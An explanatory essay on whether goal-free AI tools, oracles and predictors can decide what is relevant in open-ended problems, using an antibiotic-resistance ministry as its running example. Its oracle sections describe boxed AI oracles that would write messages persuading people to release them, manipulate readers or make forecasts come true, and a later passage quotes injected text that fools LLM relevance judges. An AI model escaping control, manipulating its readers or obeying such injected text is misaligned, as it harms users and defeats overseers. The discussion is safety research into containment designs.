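# Whether goal-free tool, oracle and service AI systems can decide what matters in open-ended problems

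## What goal-free systems are, and four decisions about what matters

Goal-free AI systems are proposed systems that would be highly competent but have no preference about how the world turns out. They would answer questions, draw up plans, carry out set tasks or predict events, and people would decide what to do with the results. The main attraction is safety, since a system with no preference about the outcome would have no reason to deceive its users or get in their way. But many of the problems people most want help with are open-ended, meaning that nobody has fixed in advance what the question is, which considerations are relevant or what would count as success. Someone or something then has to decide what deserves attention, and researchers disagree about whether a system without goals can do that.

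Suppose a health ministry asks an AI system what to do about antibiotic resistance, in which bacteria evolve to survive the drugs that used to kill them. The request is sensible, but nobody can answer it as it stands, because the ministry might want family doctors to prescribe fewer antibiotics, farms to stop giving them to healthy animals, or drug companies to develop something new. The ministry might also be unsure whose deaths to count. A hospital that uses its last-resort drugs freely will save patients this winter, but bacteria will become resistant to those drugs sooner, leaving them less effective for people who fall ill later.

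If the officials settle on unnecessary prescriptions, prescribing records are clearly relevant. The length of a doctor's appointment may be too, because writing a prescription is quicker than explaining why a patient doesn't need one. The price of animal feed seems irrelevant, but it would matter if the officials had asked about farms. Effort also has to be divided. A system with a thousand hours of computing time could spend them simulating how resistant strains spread through hospital wards or reading every trial of a prescribing reform, and no reference book gives the right split. Finally, the work has to stop at some point, even though another month might produce a much better policy or only more supporting detail.

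The four relevance decisions are which question to ask, what to consider in answering it, where to spend effort, and when an answer is good enough. A question, fact, hypothesis or step is relevant if it is worth attention, given some purpose or interest. The decisions don't come in a fixed order. A week on hospital wards may reveal that many patients arrive already carrying the resistant strain, and then the ministry has to go back and ask a different question.

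### The frame problem

In AI, the problem of deciding what to consider is known as the frame problem, which began as a technical problem in formal logic. In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes found that stating what an action changes does not settle what it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules, one giving an object's colour after someone paints it, the other its position after someone moves it. If someone paints a red object blue and then carries it into the garden, the rules give its new position but not its colour, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties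 need close to 100,000. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

The broader difficulty that took over the name is not. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates it with three robots, each of which must rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first pulls out the wagon that holds the battery but fails to infer that this will bring the bomb along too. The bomb goes off while the second is still deducing side effects, such as how many turns the wagon's wheels will make. The third can label implications as irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, listing the thousands it should ignore. A reasoner cannot check every fact for relevance, because the checking uses up the time it was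 meant to save, and nobody can write a rule for skipping the irrelevant facts without already knowing which they are. The philosopher Jerry Fodor added that no boundary drawn beforehand is safe, since anything could turn out to bear on the consequences of an act or the truth of a theory. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

Relevance also depends on the task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. The cup being ready to fill matters if the robot's job is to make tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if its job is to clean the cupboard. Relevance therefore requires a purpose, but the example doesn't show whose. It may be enough that a person gave the robot its job, although some critics hold that nothing can be relevant to a system that does not itself care what happens.

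It would be natural to hope that a good enough predictor escapes all this. Dennett argues that it would not. Give the robot perfect knowledge of probabilities, he suggests, so that it knows there is a 0.5 chance that the door opens inwards and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to find that last number in a haystack of equally well-founded ones. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes a similar point in the language of statistics. To predict a quantity Y, an analyst picks some variable X and applies the law of total probability:

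Pr(Y) = Σₓ Pr(Y | X = x) · Pr(X = x)

If Y is next year's number of resistant bloodstream infections, X could be hospital prescribing, farm sales of antibiotics or the phase of the moon. The equation holds for all of them, so it doesn't help in choosing among them. The paper concludes that new relevance can enter a system only from outside, through another vantage point, another witness or exploration. Another witness is outside the system, but a machine could explore by itself, and it would then need some way to choose where to explore.

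People face the same difficulty and more or less manage. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, reply to Fodor that no mind weighs all the relevant evidence it has. For example, someone cooking for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food, settles on osso bucco, and never recalls her remark that good veal has become impossible to find. On their account, information is more relevant the more it changes one's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. People then need no master rule for when to stop thinking, because lines of thought compete for the same mental resources, and effort shifts from those with falling returns to those with rising returns. Sperber and Wilson admit that such a mechanism would abandon some lines of thought with great hidden promise.

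Fodor later replied that human limits explain why there must be a boundary but not how anyone draws it in the right place. Sperber and Wilson's partial answer is that evolution and learning have already biased human attention towards looming objects, sudden noises and one's own children. That works for an animal, but the designer of an AI system needs a substitute for those biases, and the obvious candidate is the record of what people found worth writing about.

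There is some evidence that training on human text supplies a sense of relevance. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 language models a list of ten facts about a city, among them a broken-down car, an apartment building close to collapse and mimosa in bloom, and asked which of them should affect a visitor's route to the library. A follow-up closed one of the paths and added a museum trip by train. Several commercial models scored consistently high over five trials each. The test is small, with a single task and marking criteria that Oka devised, and later models are much stronger than those of 2025. The larger limitation is that the prompt supplied both the destination and the ten facts. Sorting a short list for a known purpose is among the easier things the ministry needs, and nobody will give the ministry such a list.

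### Three things that people call a goal

An outcome goal is a preference about how the world turns out that shapes what a system does, such as a chess engine's preference for winning over losing. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a chess engine goal-directed because of this preference. Its general test is whether a system favours one outcome in its environment over another when all else is equal. The paper describes a predictor that the AI safety organisation LawZero is building. It treats goal-directedness as one of three components of agency, alongside intelligence and the range of actions open to a system.

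An accuracy objective is a training or scoring target that rewards only the match between predictions and evidence. For example, a weather model might be scored each day by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the true chance of rain is 30%, the model earns its best average score by forecasting 30%, and the score doesn't favor rain or sunshine in itself. If rainy days count double, the best forecast rises to 0.6/1.3, or about 46%. Fornasiere and colleagues use this kind of double weighting as their example of how a preference gets into a classifier. The preference is mild, because the model overpredicts rain but does nothing to cause it. Still, somebody chose the weights, and a ministry that fears a missed outbreak more than a false alarm might well want unequal ones.

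An assigned goal is an aim that a person sets for one bounded task, and it ends with the task. For example, the ministry might commission a report on hospital prescribing, due in March. The writer will do goal-directed search, which means choosing among possible steps by how well they are expected to bring about a target. The writer might choose to start with one dataset rather than another, interview the chief pharmacist, and not visit the farms. But the ministry set the target, which no longer applies once the report is delivered. The commission does not require the writer to care whether resistance ever falls.

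In these proposals, "without goals" usually means "without outcome goals". Until the parties agree on that definition, much of their argument is about words. A critic who says that a weather model has a goal, to minimise its error, and a designer who says that it has none may agree on every fact about how the model works. The same confusion affects a favourite example of Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, whom *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes at length in order to disagree with him. Google Maps, he wrote, scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best, and it has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. He granted that one could fit a utility function to its behaviour, as to any behaviour. His own recipe for such a system also starts by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, which is a search towards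 a target set by the driver. Whether the software is "goal-free" therefore depends on which sense of goal is meant.

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only to predict human text can easily acquire goals afterwards, through training on instructions, rewards or a scaffold. A scaffold is the explicit code around a model that determines which queries it receives and what happens to its answers. The high scorers in the library test were all commercial assistants whose makers had tuned them to follow instructions, so their results are weak evidence about what a pure predictor would notice.

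### Open-ended problems and open-ended systems

"Will this strain survive this drug at this dose?" is a hard question in some laboratories, but it is a closed one: it states what to find out, and a culture dish settles the answer. The ministry's problem is open-ended in the sense given at the start. Machine-learning researchers also apply the word to systems, and Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, have made that usage precise. They imagine a system that produces a series of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs or policy proposals, and an observer who tries to predict the later ones from the earlier. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output meets two conditions:

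- Novelty: for an observer whose knowledge stops at t, there is always a harder artifact further on. For every T after t there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: seeing more of the series makes any given artifact easier to predict. For t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A television showing random static fails on novelty, because a viewer who has learned the distribution of the noise has nothing further to learn. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails on learnability, because past channels don't help the viewer predict the next. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could learn nothing from it and a vastly knowledgeable alien would find nothing new in it. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. Hughes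 and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world, whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

Hughes and colleagues place interest in the observer's choice of error measure, not in the two conditions. The interesting features of an artifact are those the observer has decided are useful to learn about. A finance official and a microbiologist reading the same stream of proposals on antibiotic resistance would therefore score different things. Because the observer decides what is interesting, a system can be open-ended without having any preferences, and the definition deliberately includes biological evolution. But the definition also requires the observer to fix the error measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. That fits the ministry badly, because it may learn halfway through what it should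 have been looking for. Hughes and colleagues also expect large models trained on human data to judge for themselves which artifacts are interesting enough to explore further, which would move some of the observer's work into the machine.

### The designs and the question to put to them

Four kinds of system recur in the proposals. An oracle only answers questions, so the ministry would have to supply the question. A tool computes and displays options or plans, such as a ranked list of prescribing reforms, and leaves the choice and the action to people. An AI service delivers a bounded result for a task using limited time and resources, such as a summary of every trial of rapid testing by Friday. A predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, including statements about how infections would change if the ministry banned a drug on farms.

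Any of these designs might do well on hospital prescribing once somebody has asked about it. They differ in how a vague worry about resistance becomes that request, and in what steers the work afterwards. An official could steer it, or code that ranks the options, a habit of attention learned from human writing, or a preference that training produced without anyone intending it. So the question for each design is who or what makes the four decisions, and whether making them involves a goal.

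## Oracles and tools that answer the questions people ask

The simplest proposal leaves as much as possible to the person who asks. A health official may be unsure whether this winter's patients should count for more than patients ten years from now, but officials and voters can debate that, and a computer can be useful without resolving the question. The official asks the system a question, reads the result it computes, and decides what to do. If the result doesn't address what the official needs to know, the official changes the question and tries again. People already use spreadsheets and databases this way, and none of these steps requires the software to prefer one outcome to another.

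### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky made the best-known case for this arrangement in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage in which he complained that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, because the driver can follow the route it shows, change the parameters to get another, or ignore it.

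According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ in one instruction. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would score well on P. He thought programmers could nearly always replace the instruction to execute the action with one to display it. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead list its top candidates with a score beside each.

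A year earlier he had sketched such a program in an exchange of emails with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who took the institute's side. As Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) set it out, the program would run through four steps:

1. Build a scoring function from what the user types in.
2. Predict the outcome of every possible action, using a fixed set of data.
3. Score each predicted outcome and keep the best.
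4. Report the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

The user could then add a constraint or change the request. Karnofsky believed that only the prediction in step 2 needed to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn said that this was the step that worried him, and later said that all the potential problems were hidden in it.

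One of those problems is how much effort to spend on a question. Tallinn asked what would stop the system from taking over more and more hardware to answer a really hard one, such as whether P equals NP, a famous puzzle about which problems computers can solve quickly. Karnofsky had described a program that works only with its existing hardware and data, so people would set the limit. People would also decide whether to collect missing data. For example, the tool might display a proposal to swab every patient on arrival at twenty hospitals, with its reasons, for officials to approve or reject. Karnofsky did allow for a few safe, preset ways of collecting data, and for more freedom once people had seen the system work well in a given field.

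Tallinn also pointed out that a short loop of code that asked the tool for the best next step and then carried it out would turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true. Whether economic pressure would lead people to write that loop is a separate question from whether the tool is useful without it.

### Oracles and the people who read them

A tool displays plans, while an oracle does not have to plan anything. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) warn in *Thinking inside the box* that even an AI confined to answering questions presents considerable challenges.

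Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that answering natural-language questions in every domain is "AI-complete", meaning roughly that anyone who can build a machine to do it can build human-level general AI. Such a machine could probably grasp human intentions fairly well. That helps the case for letting the asker decide what is relevant, because the official could ask a loose question and rely on the oracle to work out what the question meant.

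An open-ended question has many true answers. Bostrom distinguishes oracles that take only yes/no questions from those that take open-ended ones and must rank the possible truthful answers. If a health ministry asks why resistant infections are rising, "because bacteria reproduce" is true but useless. Even a completely honest oracle needs some way to put the useful truths first, as a search engine does when it orders web pages.

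An oracle might also have its own reasons for choosing one truth over another. In Bostrom's account, as summarised in *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle could be a tool with no aims or an agent whose only permitted action is to answer. Karnofsky objected that the institute's writers pictured only the agent, an unfriendly mind trapped in a box. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately consider such an agent in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it maximises its reward and gets the highest possible reward if it escapes, and that at least one message it could write would eventually persuade people to release it. Such an oracle will always write that message. A design that is safe under these assumptions should also be safe under milder ones.

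### The counterfactual oracle

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Suppose the ministry asks how many resistant bloodstream infections its hospitals will record next year, and the oracle produces a number, o. A random draw then settles what happens. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, say, the operators switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only afterwards read o. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, no person ever sees the number. An automatic system stores it, waits a year, looks up the true count F and gives a reward that depends on how close o came:

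R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Since the oracle is scored only when there is an erasure, its best answer is E(F | E), the number of infections to expect if nobody reads the forecast. An unread forecast can't change how many people fall ill, so the oracle can't improve its score by changing the world.

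Suppose the oracle could write either its honest estimate, 10,000, or a message so alarming that officials would hand over control of the hospitals' computers. If people read the answer, the oracle scores zero either way, because it is already off. If nobody reads it, the alarming message persuades nobody and scores badly as a forecast. The honest estimate therefore never scores worse and sometimes scores better, provided that the oracle can't tamper with the automatic scoring.

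The design also deals with forecasts that come true because people believe them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If investors saw a forecast, the company earned 70% of its usual profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. For a company that would ordinarily earn 6, an oracle scored on its published forecasts could announce 10.5 and be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle, scored only on unread forecasts, learns to answer 6. If that forecast is published, the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong by 1.8. In the experiment, the error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

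That kind of error is welcome in a warning. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove wrong because people act on them. If the ministry acts on a forecast of 10,000 infections and only 7,000 occur, the forecast was wrong but useful. The paper also proposes a variant in which the erasures happen in the system's planning model, not in the real world.

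This works only for questions whose answers a machine can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful reply only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. Likewise, if the ministry wants to know how infections would change after a ban on farm antibiotics, it has to be willing to impose the ban whenever an erasure occurs, without having seen the forecast. It can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which officials had read the second one's answer. The ministry can ask hundreds of checkable questions at once, since the oracle can add up the scores. But "What should we do about antibiotic resistance?" isn't checkable, because there is no F to look up.

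### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that people have judged safe. At the extreme the list is "yes" and "no". Suppose the ministry lists five hospitals and asks which will have the most resistant infections next month. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a reward formula for picking stocks that also works here:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

|L| is the length of the list and r(o) is where the chosen hospital finishes. The oracle gets 1 if its choice has the most infections, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it comes last. The message that would talk an official into releasing it is not on the list, and the name of a hospital is unlikely to have that effect. The reward must also cover one answer at a time. Otherwise an oracle could give a series of harmless answers that together did harm.

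This takes away the means of escape, but it doesn't take away every incentive to influence the reader. Suppose hospital B really is heading for the worst month. If the oracle names hospital C, the ministry might send extra testing teams there, and they might find enough unnoticed infections to put C at the top. The oracle would then get full marks for an answer that it had made true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving":

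argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

∅ stands for a blank answer, and o′ runs over the list. The best answer must be the same whether the oracle gives an answer or a blank. The hospital question fails this condition if the testing teams follow the forecast, and meets it if they keep to a fixed schedule.

The design limits the oracle to short answers, but it can handle questions with no agreed measure of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a funder who asks the oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. The funder backs the oracle's choice and another project drawn at random, compares them later and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The comparison can be entirely subjective, which suits people who can recognise a good result when they see it. The ministry could do this with 32 possible reforms, trying the oracle's pick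 in one region and a random one in another. This partly addresses an open-ended problem, because officials don't have to define success beforehand, though they still have to think of the 32 reforms.

Officials also can't get around the limit by adding oracles. Suppose they can safely read at most five bits of information, enough to choose among 32 answers. Two oracles giving five bits each could pick one of 1,024 reforms, but the two halves could combine into a harmful message unless officials can check the first before asking for the second.

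Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles both have goals. They maximise reward and, by assumption, would escape if they could. The counterfactual oracle can gain reward only by being accurate. The low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded for what happens after people act on its answer, so it has an outcome goal, though one that lasts for a single question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) instead aim to train a predictor that is highly unlikely to develop preferences.

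### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Karnofsky found the argument vague and said that it ignored ordinary software. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) responded by looking more closely at the program Karnofsky had sketched.

He first objected to the instruction to go through every possible action. Even map software doesn't check every route. A standard method, A* search, extends the most promising partial routes first, guided by an estimate of the distance left. If that is too slow, a programmer can use a weighted version, which may miss the shortest route but finds one whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. The route shown then depends on the details of the algorithm as well as the driver's request.

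The harder the problem, the more the algorithm determines the answer. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Yudkowsky concluded that a general planner's answer will depend on both the user's criterion and what the system can easily invent. The user sees the winning plan but cannot know which plans the search never reached.

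Yudkowsky also argued that the system would have to select which consequences to display, because every action has an enormous number of them and a complete list would be useless. In the discussion below his reply, he wrote that a question about the effects of a plan means "What are the effects I care about". Suppose there are two ways to rescue his grandmother from a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. A system with no information that people value music might leave out the loss. It might also recommend a plan to free up computer storage without mentioning that the plan overwrites everyone's music. Requiring the system to report all changes to files would catch that, but the system would then also report every change to its own internal files.

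Requiring that the user understand the plan is also not enough. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Nobody wanted this result, but it scores well if the system is judged only on cost and accuracy and chooses its words by their effect on the reader.

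Karnofsky answered that the part of the program that displays the plan should be a fixed procedure with no score to maximise, so that it would not choose words for their effect. A second fixed procedure should answer follow-up questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" People would examine the plan, adjust the criterion, run the program again and act only once they were satisfied. He granted that this might be difficult but noted that software developers do it regularly. He could not understand the raw calculations inside Google Maps, but the map on the screen showed him what the software predicted and let him question it.

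Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about how far that experience would carry over. Yudkowsky cited the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be very hard to work out why it recommended any particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for doing that, but neither had checked. Yudkowsky's better point was that a person watching a fast, complicated program can follow only a fraction of it, and needs another program to pick out the significant parts.

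Karnofsky has the stronger position on goals. Yudkowsky shows that a planner needs a criterion of importance, but that criterion can be a setting that the user reads and changes. An official could ask for a table of reforms with columns for cost, prescriptions avoided and deaths among patients over 65. The choice of columns expresses what the ministry cares about, anybody can inspect it, and the software that fills in the table needs no preference about the numbers. A missing column is harder to deal with, because nobody will ask about music if nobody thinks of it. The official can have the system suggest more columns, and a system that predicts people well may suggest good ones, since it can predict what someone cares about without caring about it. But the official is then relying on the system's judgement of what is relevant, which no setting displays.

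### The ministry's four decisions

Suppose an official asks for the cheapest way to cut unnecessary hospital prescriptions by a fifth within two years. The table shows who would decide what under each design.

| Decision | Tool | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask | The official, in words that the system has to interpret | The official, as a quantity that a machine can check | The official, by listing the answers and choosing what to reward |
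| What to consider | The system, apart from the data and constraints that people supply | The system | The official for the possible answers, the system for the evidence |
| Where to spend effort | People cap the total and the system divides it | People cap the total and the system divides it | People cap the total and the system divides it |
| When an answer is good enough | A stopping rule in the code, after which the official accepts the plan or runs it again | A stopping rule in the code | A stopping rule in the code, with the official's verdict coming later |

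The tool's unreported choices could easily change the policy. If its search starts from rules about who may prescribe what, it may never consider longer appointments, and the official will see ten reforms with careful cost estimates and no sign that another was possible. Its report might include the fall in prescriptions but omit the patients who needed a drug and didn't get one. A careful official would ask about those patients, and the tool would provide the information.

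People can decide when a system should stop searching more easily in some problems than in others. A driver could tell a route planner to accept any route within 10% of the shortest distance, because weighted A* search can guarantee that margin if it uses an estimate that never exceeds the true distance left to travel. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how far a draft policy is from the best one, so an official can set a time limit but not a standard of quality.

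The official chooses the question under all three designs, and may choose badly. Bostrom lists limited protection against foolish use as a weakness of oracles. If most of the resistant strains are coming from farms, an official who asks about hospital prescriptions will get a very good plan for hospitals that doesn't address the main source of those strains.

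## Relevance to a user in search engines

An official who can't think of every column for the table needs software that finds what matters to its user. Search engines have done a version of this for decades and are the best working precedent for such a tool. The official types a few words, and the engine picks ten pages out of billions without having any goal about whether resistance rises or falls.

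One classic method ranks documents by counting words. A search word adds more to a document's score the more often it occurs there and the fewer other documents contain it. The usual weight for rarity is log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that 200,000 documents out of a million contain "hospital" and only 100 contain "colistin", a last-resort antibiotic. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0.7 and 4, so one mention of "colistin" adds nearly six times as much to the score as one mention of "hospital". This calculation uses no preference about patients. But it establishes only that the words match, and researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search systems, have argued since the 1950s about what else relevance involves.

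### Relevant to whom?

In 1971 W. S. Cooper proposed a purely logical definition, which Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, gives in symbols. Take a possible answer r, such as "strain K survives colistin", and a sentence s from some document. Then s is relevant to r if there is a set of sentences M such that:

s ∈ M, M ⊨ r, and M − {s} ⊭ r

In words, M proves r, and the proof fails without s. A sentence that plays the same part in proving that r is false also counts. Suppose one document says that K carries a certain gene and another says that every strain with that gene survives colistin. Both are relevant because they prove the answer together but not separately. A third document, which says that doctors first found K in a hospital in the north, is about K but isn't relevant, because the proof doesn't need it.

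Cooper's definition does not depend on who is asking. In 1973, Patrick Wilson tried to improve on it with "situational relevance", which also depends on the person's circumstances, goals and what they already know. A paper that the official read last week may still be part of the proof, but it is no longer worth showing to them. Wilson also wanted to count evidence that makes an answer more probable without proving it, which is usually the only kind a health ministry has.

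The information scientist Tefko Saracevic tried to fit these ideas together. In *Relevance*, Saracevic (1975) treated relevance as a measure of how effectively a source communicates with its recipient. His later review (Saracevic, 2007) distinguished five kinds. A trial of a prescribing reform has system relevance if the engine's procedure retrieves it for the official's query, and topical relevance if it is about the same subject. It has cognitive relevance if it tells the official something new, and situational relevance if it helps the ministry decide what to do. It has affective relevance if it serves the official's own motives, which might include wanting to look decisive before an election.

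A document's relevance depends on the user's purpose, but a search engine receives only the query. *Relevance reconsidered* (Saracevic, 1996) proposes a layered model with the user's knowledge, situation and motives on one side of the screen, and the hardware, software and stored documents on the other. The layers affect one another, since reading a document may change the user's view of the problem and therefore the next query. Saracevic adds that designers and programmers build their own assumptions about relevance into the software. So the engine's lack of goals doesn't make its rankings neutral.

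### Scoring a ranking

Researchers compare search engines on test collections, which consist of documents, queries, and people's judgments of which documents are relevant to each query. The US standards agency NIST has organised the best-known series of such tests, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), since 1992. The oldest measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the engine retrieves.

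Neither takes account of order, although people read from the top. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) does. An assessor grades each document, say from 0 for useless to 3 for excellent, and each grade then counts for less the further down the document appears:

DCG = Σᵢ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the grade of the document in position i. Suppose the official searches for ways to cut unnecessary hospital prescriptions, and the engine returns four documents in this order:

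| Position | Document | Grade | Divide by | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News report about one hospital | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Trial of a prescribing reform | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | Study of antibiotics in animal feed | 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | Guide to rapid testing | 2 | 2.32 | 0.86 |

The total is 3.75. The best possible order, with the trial first and the feed study last, would score 4.76. Dividing 3.75 by 4.76 gives a normalised score of 0.79, which researchers can average over many queries.

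An engineer can adjust the ranking program until it scores well on thousands of queries like this one. The program then has an accuracy objective, because the assessors settled the grades in advance and no ranking can alter them. Its score is the same whether or not the ministry adopts the reform in the trial. People's interests enter through the query and the grades. This is good evidence that software can sort documents by their relevance to a person without an outcome goal, provided the person can express the need.

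In test collections, the person who judges relevance is often not the person who needs the information. Mizzaro reports that Lesk and Salton, in 1968, found only 30% agreement between users' judgments of relevance and other people's, but also found that the disagreement didn't affect which retrieval method performed better. Test collections are therefore more reliable for choosing between two search engines than for establishing whether one official got what the ministry needed.

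If most of the resistant strains are coming from farms, the feed study may be the most important of the four documents. The assessor was still right to give it 0, because the query was about hospitals. An engine that put it first could score at most 0.70, so it would lose points for showing the official that the question is the wrong one.

### Language models as assessors

Paying people to grade documents for relevance is expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. *Judging the Judges*, a 2025 collection, contains 42 sets of machine-made grades that eight teams produced for queries from TREC 2023.

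The models agree with people moderately well. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) measures agreement with a statistic, α, that is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For models given instructions but no worked examples, α ranged from 0.33 to 0.55. For GPT-4o, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.54 depending on the wording of the instructions. Larger models and those that reason at length were not clearly better. The models mostly differed over how useful a document must be to count as relevant, but they still ranked competing search systems similarly, much as Lesk and Salton's human judges did.

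Models have improved a lot since then, and some of that improvement probably extends to judging relevance. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), version 1.5 of one model family agreed with human judges clearly more closely than version 1 did, although a larger model of the same generation was not necessarily a better judge.

A better model wouldn't remove the objection that this kind of judging is circular. Many search systems now use a language model to rank their results. If such a system sorts the four documents by a model's grades, and the same model then grades the ranking, the normalised score is exactly 1, whatever the official would have thought. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), which tests ranking models as judges on five years of TREC queries, acknowledges this risk of bias and circularity. Using a different model as the judge helps less if both models learned similar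 tendencies from similar text.

Web page authors can also add text meant to sway a model that judges relevance. The full title of *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) includes an example, "best café near me; this paper is perfectly relevant". A human assessor would dismiss such text. Judgments from people with real needs are still necessary as a check, even if models do most of the grading.

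### Ranking by clicks and watch time

Companies that run search engines and video sites can gather evidence more cheaply by recording what users click and how long they watch. A click is a rough sign of relevance. A system trained and scored only on how well it predicts past clicks still has an accuracy objective.

The objective changes when the engineers have the system choose whichever ranking will produce the most viewing. Suppose a video site predicts that the official has a 40% chance of playing an alarming film about superbugs and would watch it for nine minutes, and a 50% chance of playing a two-minute summary of the prescribing trial. The expected viewing times are:

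film: 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 minutes
summary: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 minute

The site puts the film first, even if the official would have graded it 1 and the summary 3. Both predictions may be perfectly accurate. The problem is the rule that uses them, which favours outcomes in which people watch more. The company, not the official, chose that outcome goal.

The ranking also affects the evidence about what users want. People tend to click the top result partly because of its position, so a system that learns from clicks on its own rankings can treat the effects of those rankings as evidence of users' interests. If engineers judge the system by total viewing over a year, it can also score better by changing what people want to watch. For example, making viewers more anxious about superbugs would lead them to watch more films about superbugs. Whether training on results makes a system actively search for such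 opportunities is also a question about language models trained with rewards. In practice, search software can stop serving people's purposes while still predicting their behaviour just as well, because somebody has changed its target.

### When people can't say what they need

Even an engine that served its users faithfully would depend on their queries. Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), interviewed librarians who handled technical enquiries and described four levels of question:

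1. The visceral need, which may be only a vague dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words.
2. The conscious need, an ambiguous and rambling description in the person's mind.
3. The formalised need, a clear statement of what the person is unsure about.
4. The compromised need, the question as the person presents it to the library, adjusted to what its files seem likely to contain.

A search engine receives only the query a user types. A ministry's worry may have begun as a doctor's sense that infections were getting harder to treat, but an official's query, "reduce hospital prescriptions", leaves most of that out.

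In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) objected that most search systems looked for the document that best matched the query, as if the query described an ideal document. A document sets out what its author knows, but a query comes from a gap or inconsistency in what the user knows, which they called an anomalous state of knowledge. People in that state generally can't specify what would resolve it, because they would need to have much of the answer already.

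Belkin and colleagues interviewed 35 people about the problems behind their searches and mapped the connections between the words they used. They judged best-match searching intuitively suitable for only two of the 35. The sample is small and the researchers had a rival design to promote, so the exact proportion doesn't mean much. Current language models can also connect a question about hospitals to a study of farms that shares none of its words. This makes them better than older search software at guessing what the official left out, though they still have to guess.

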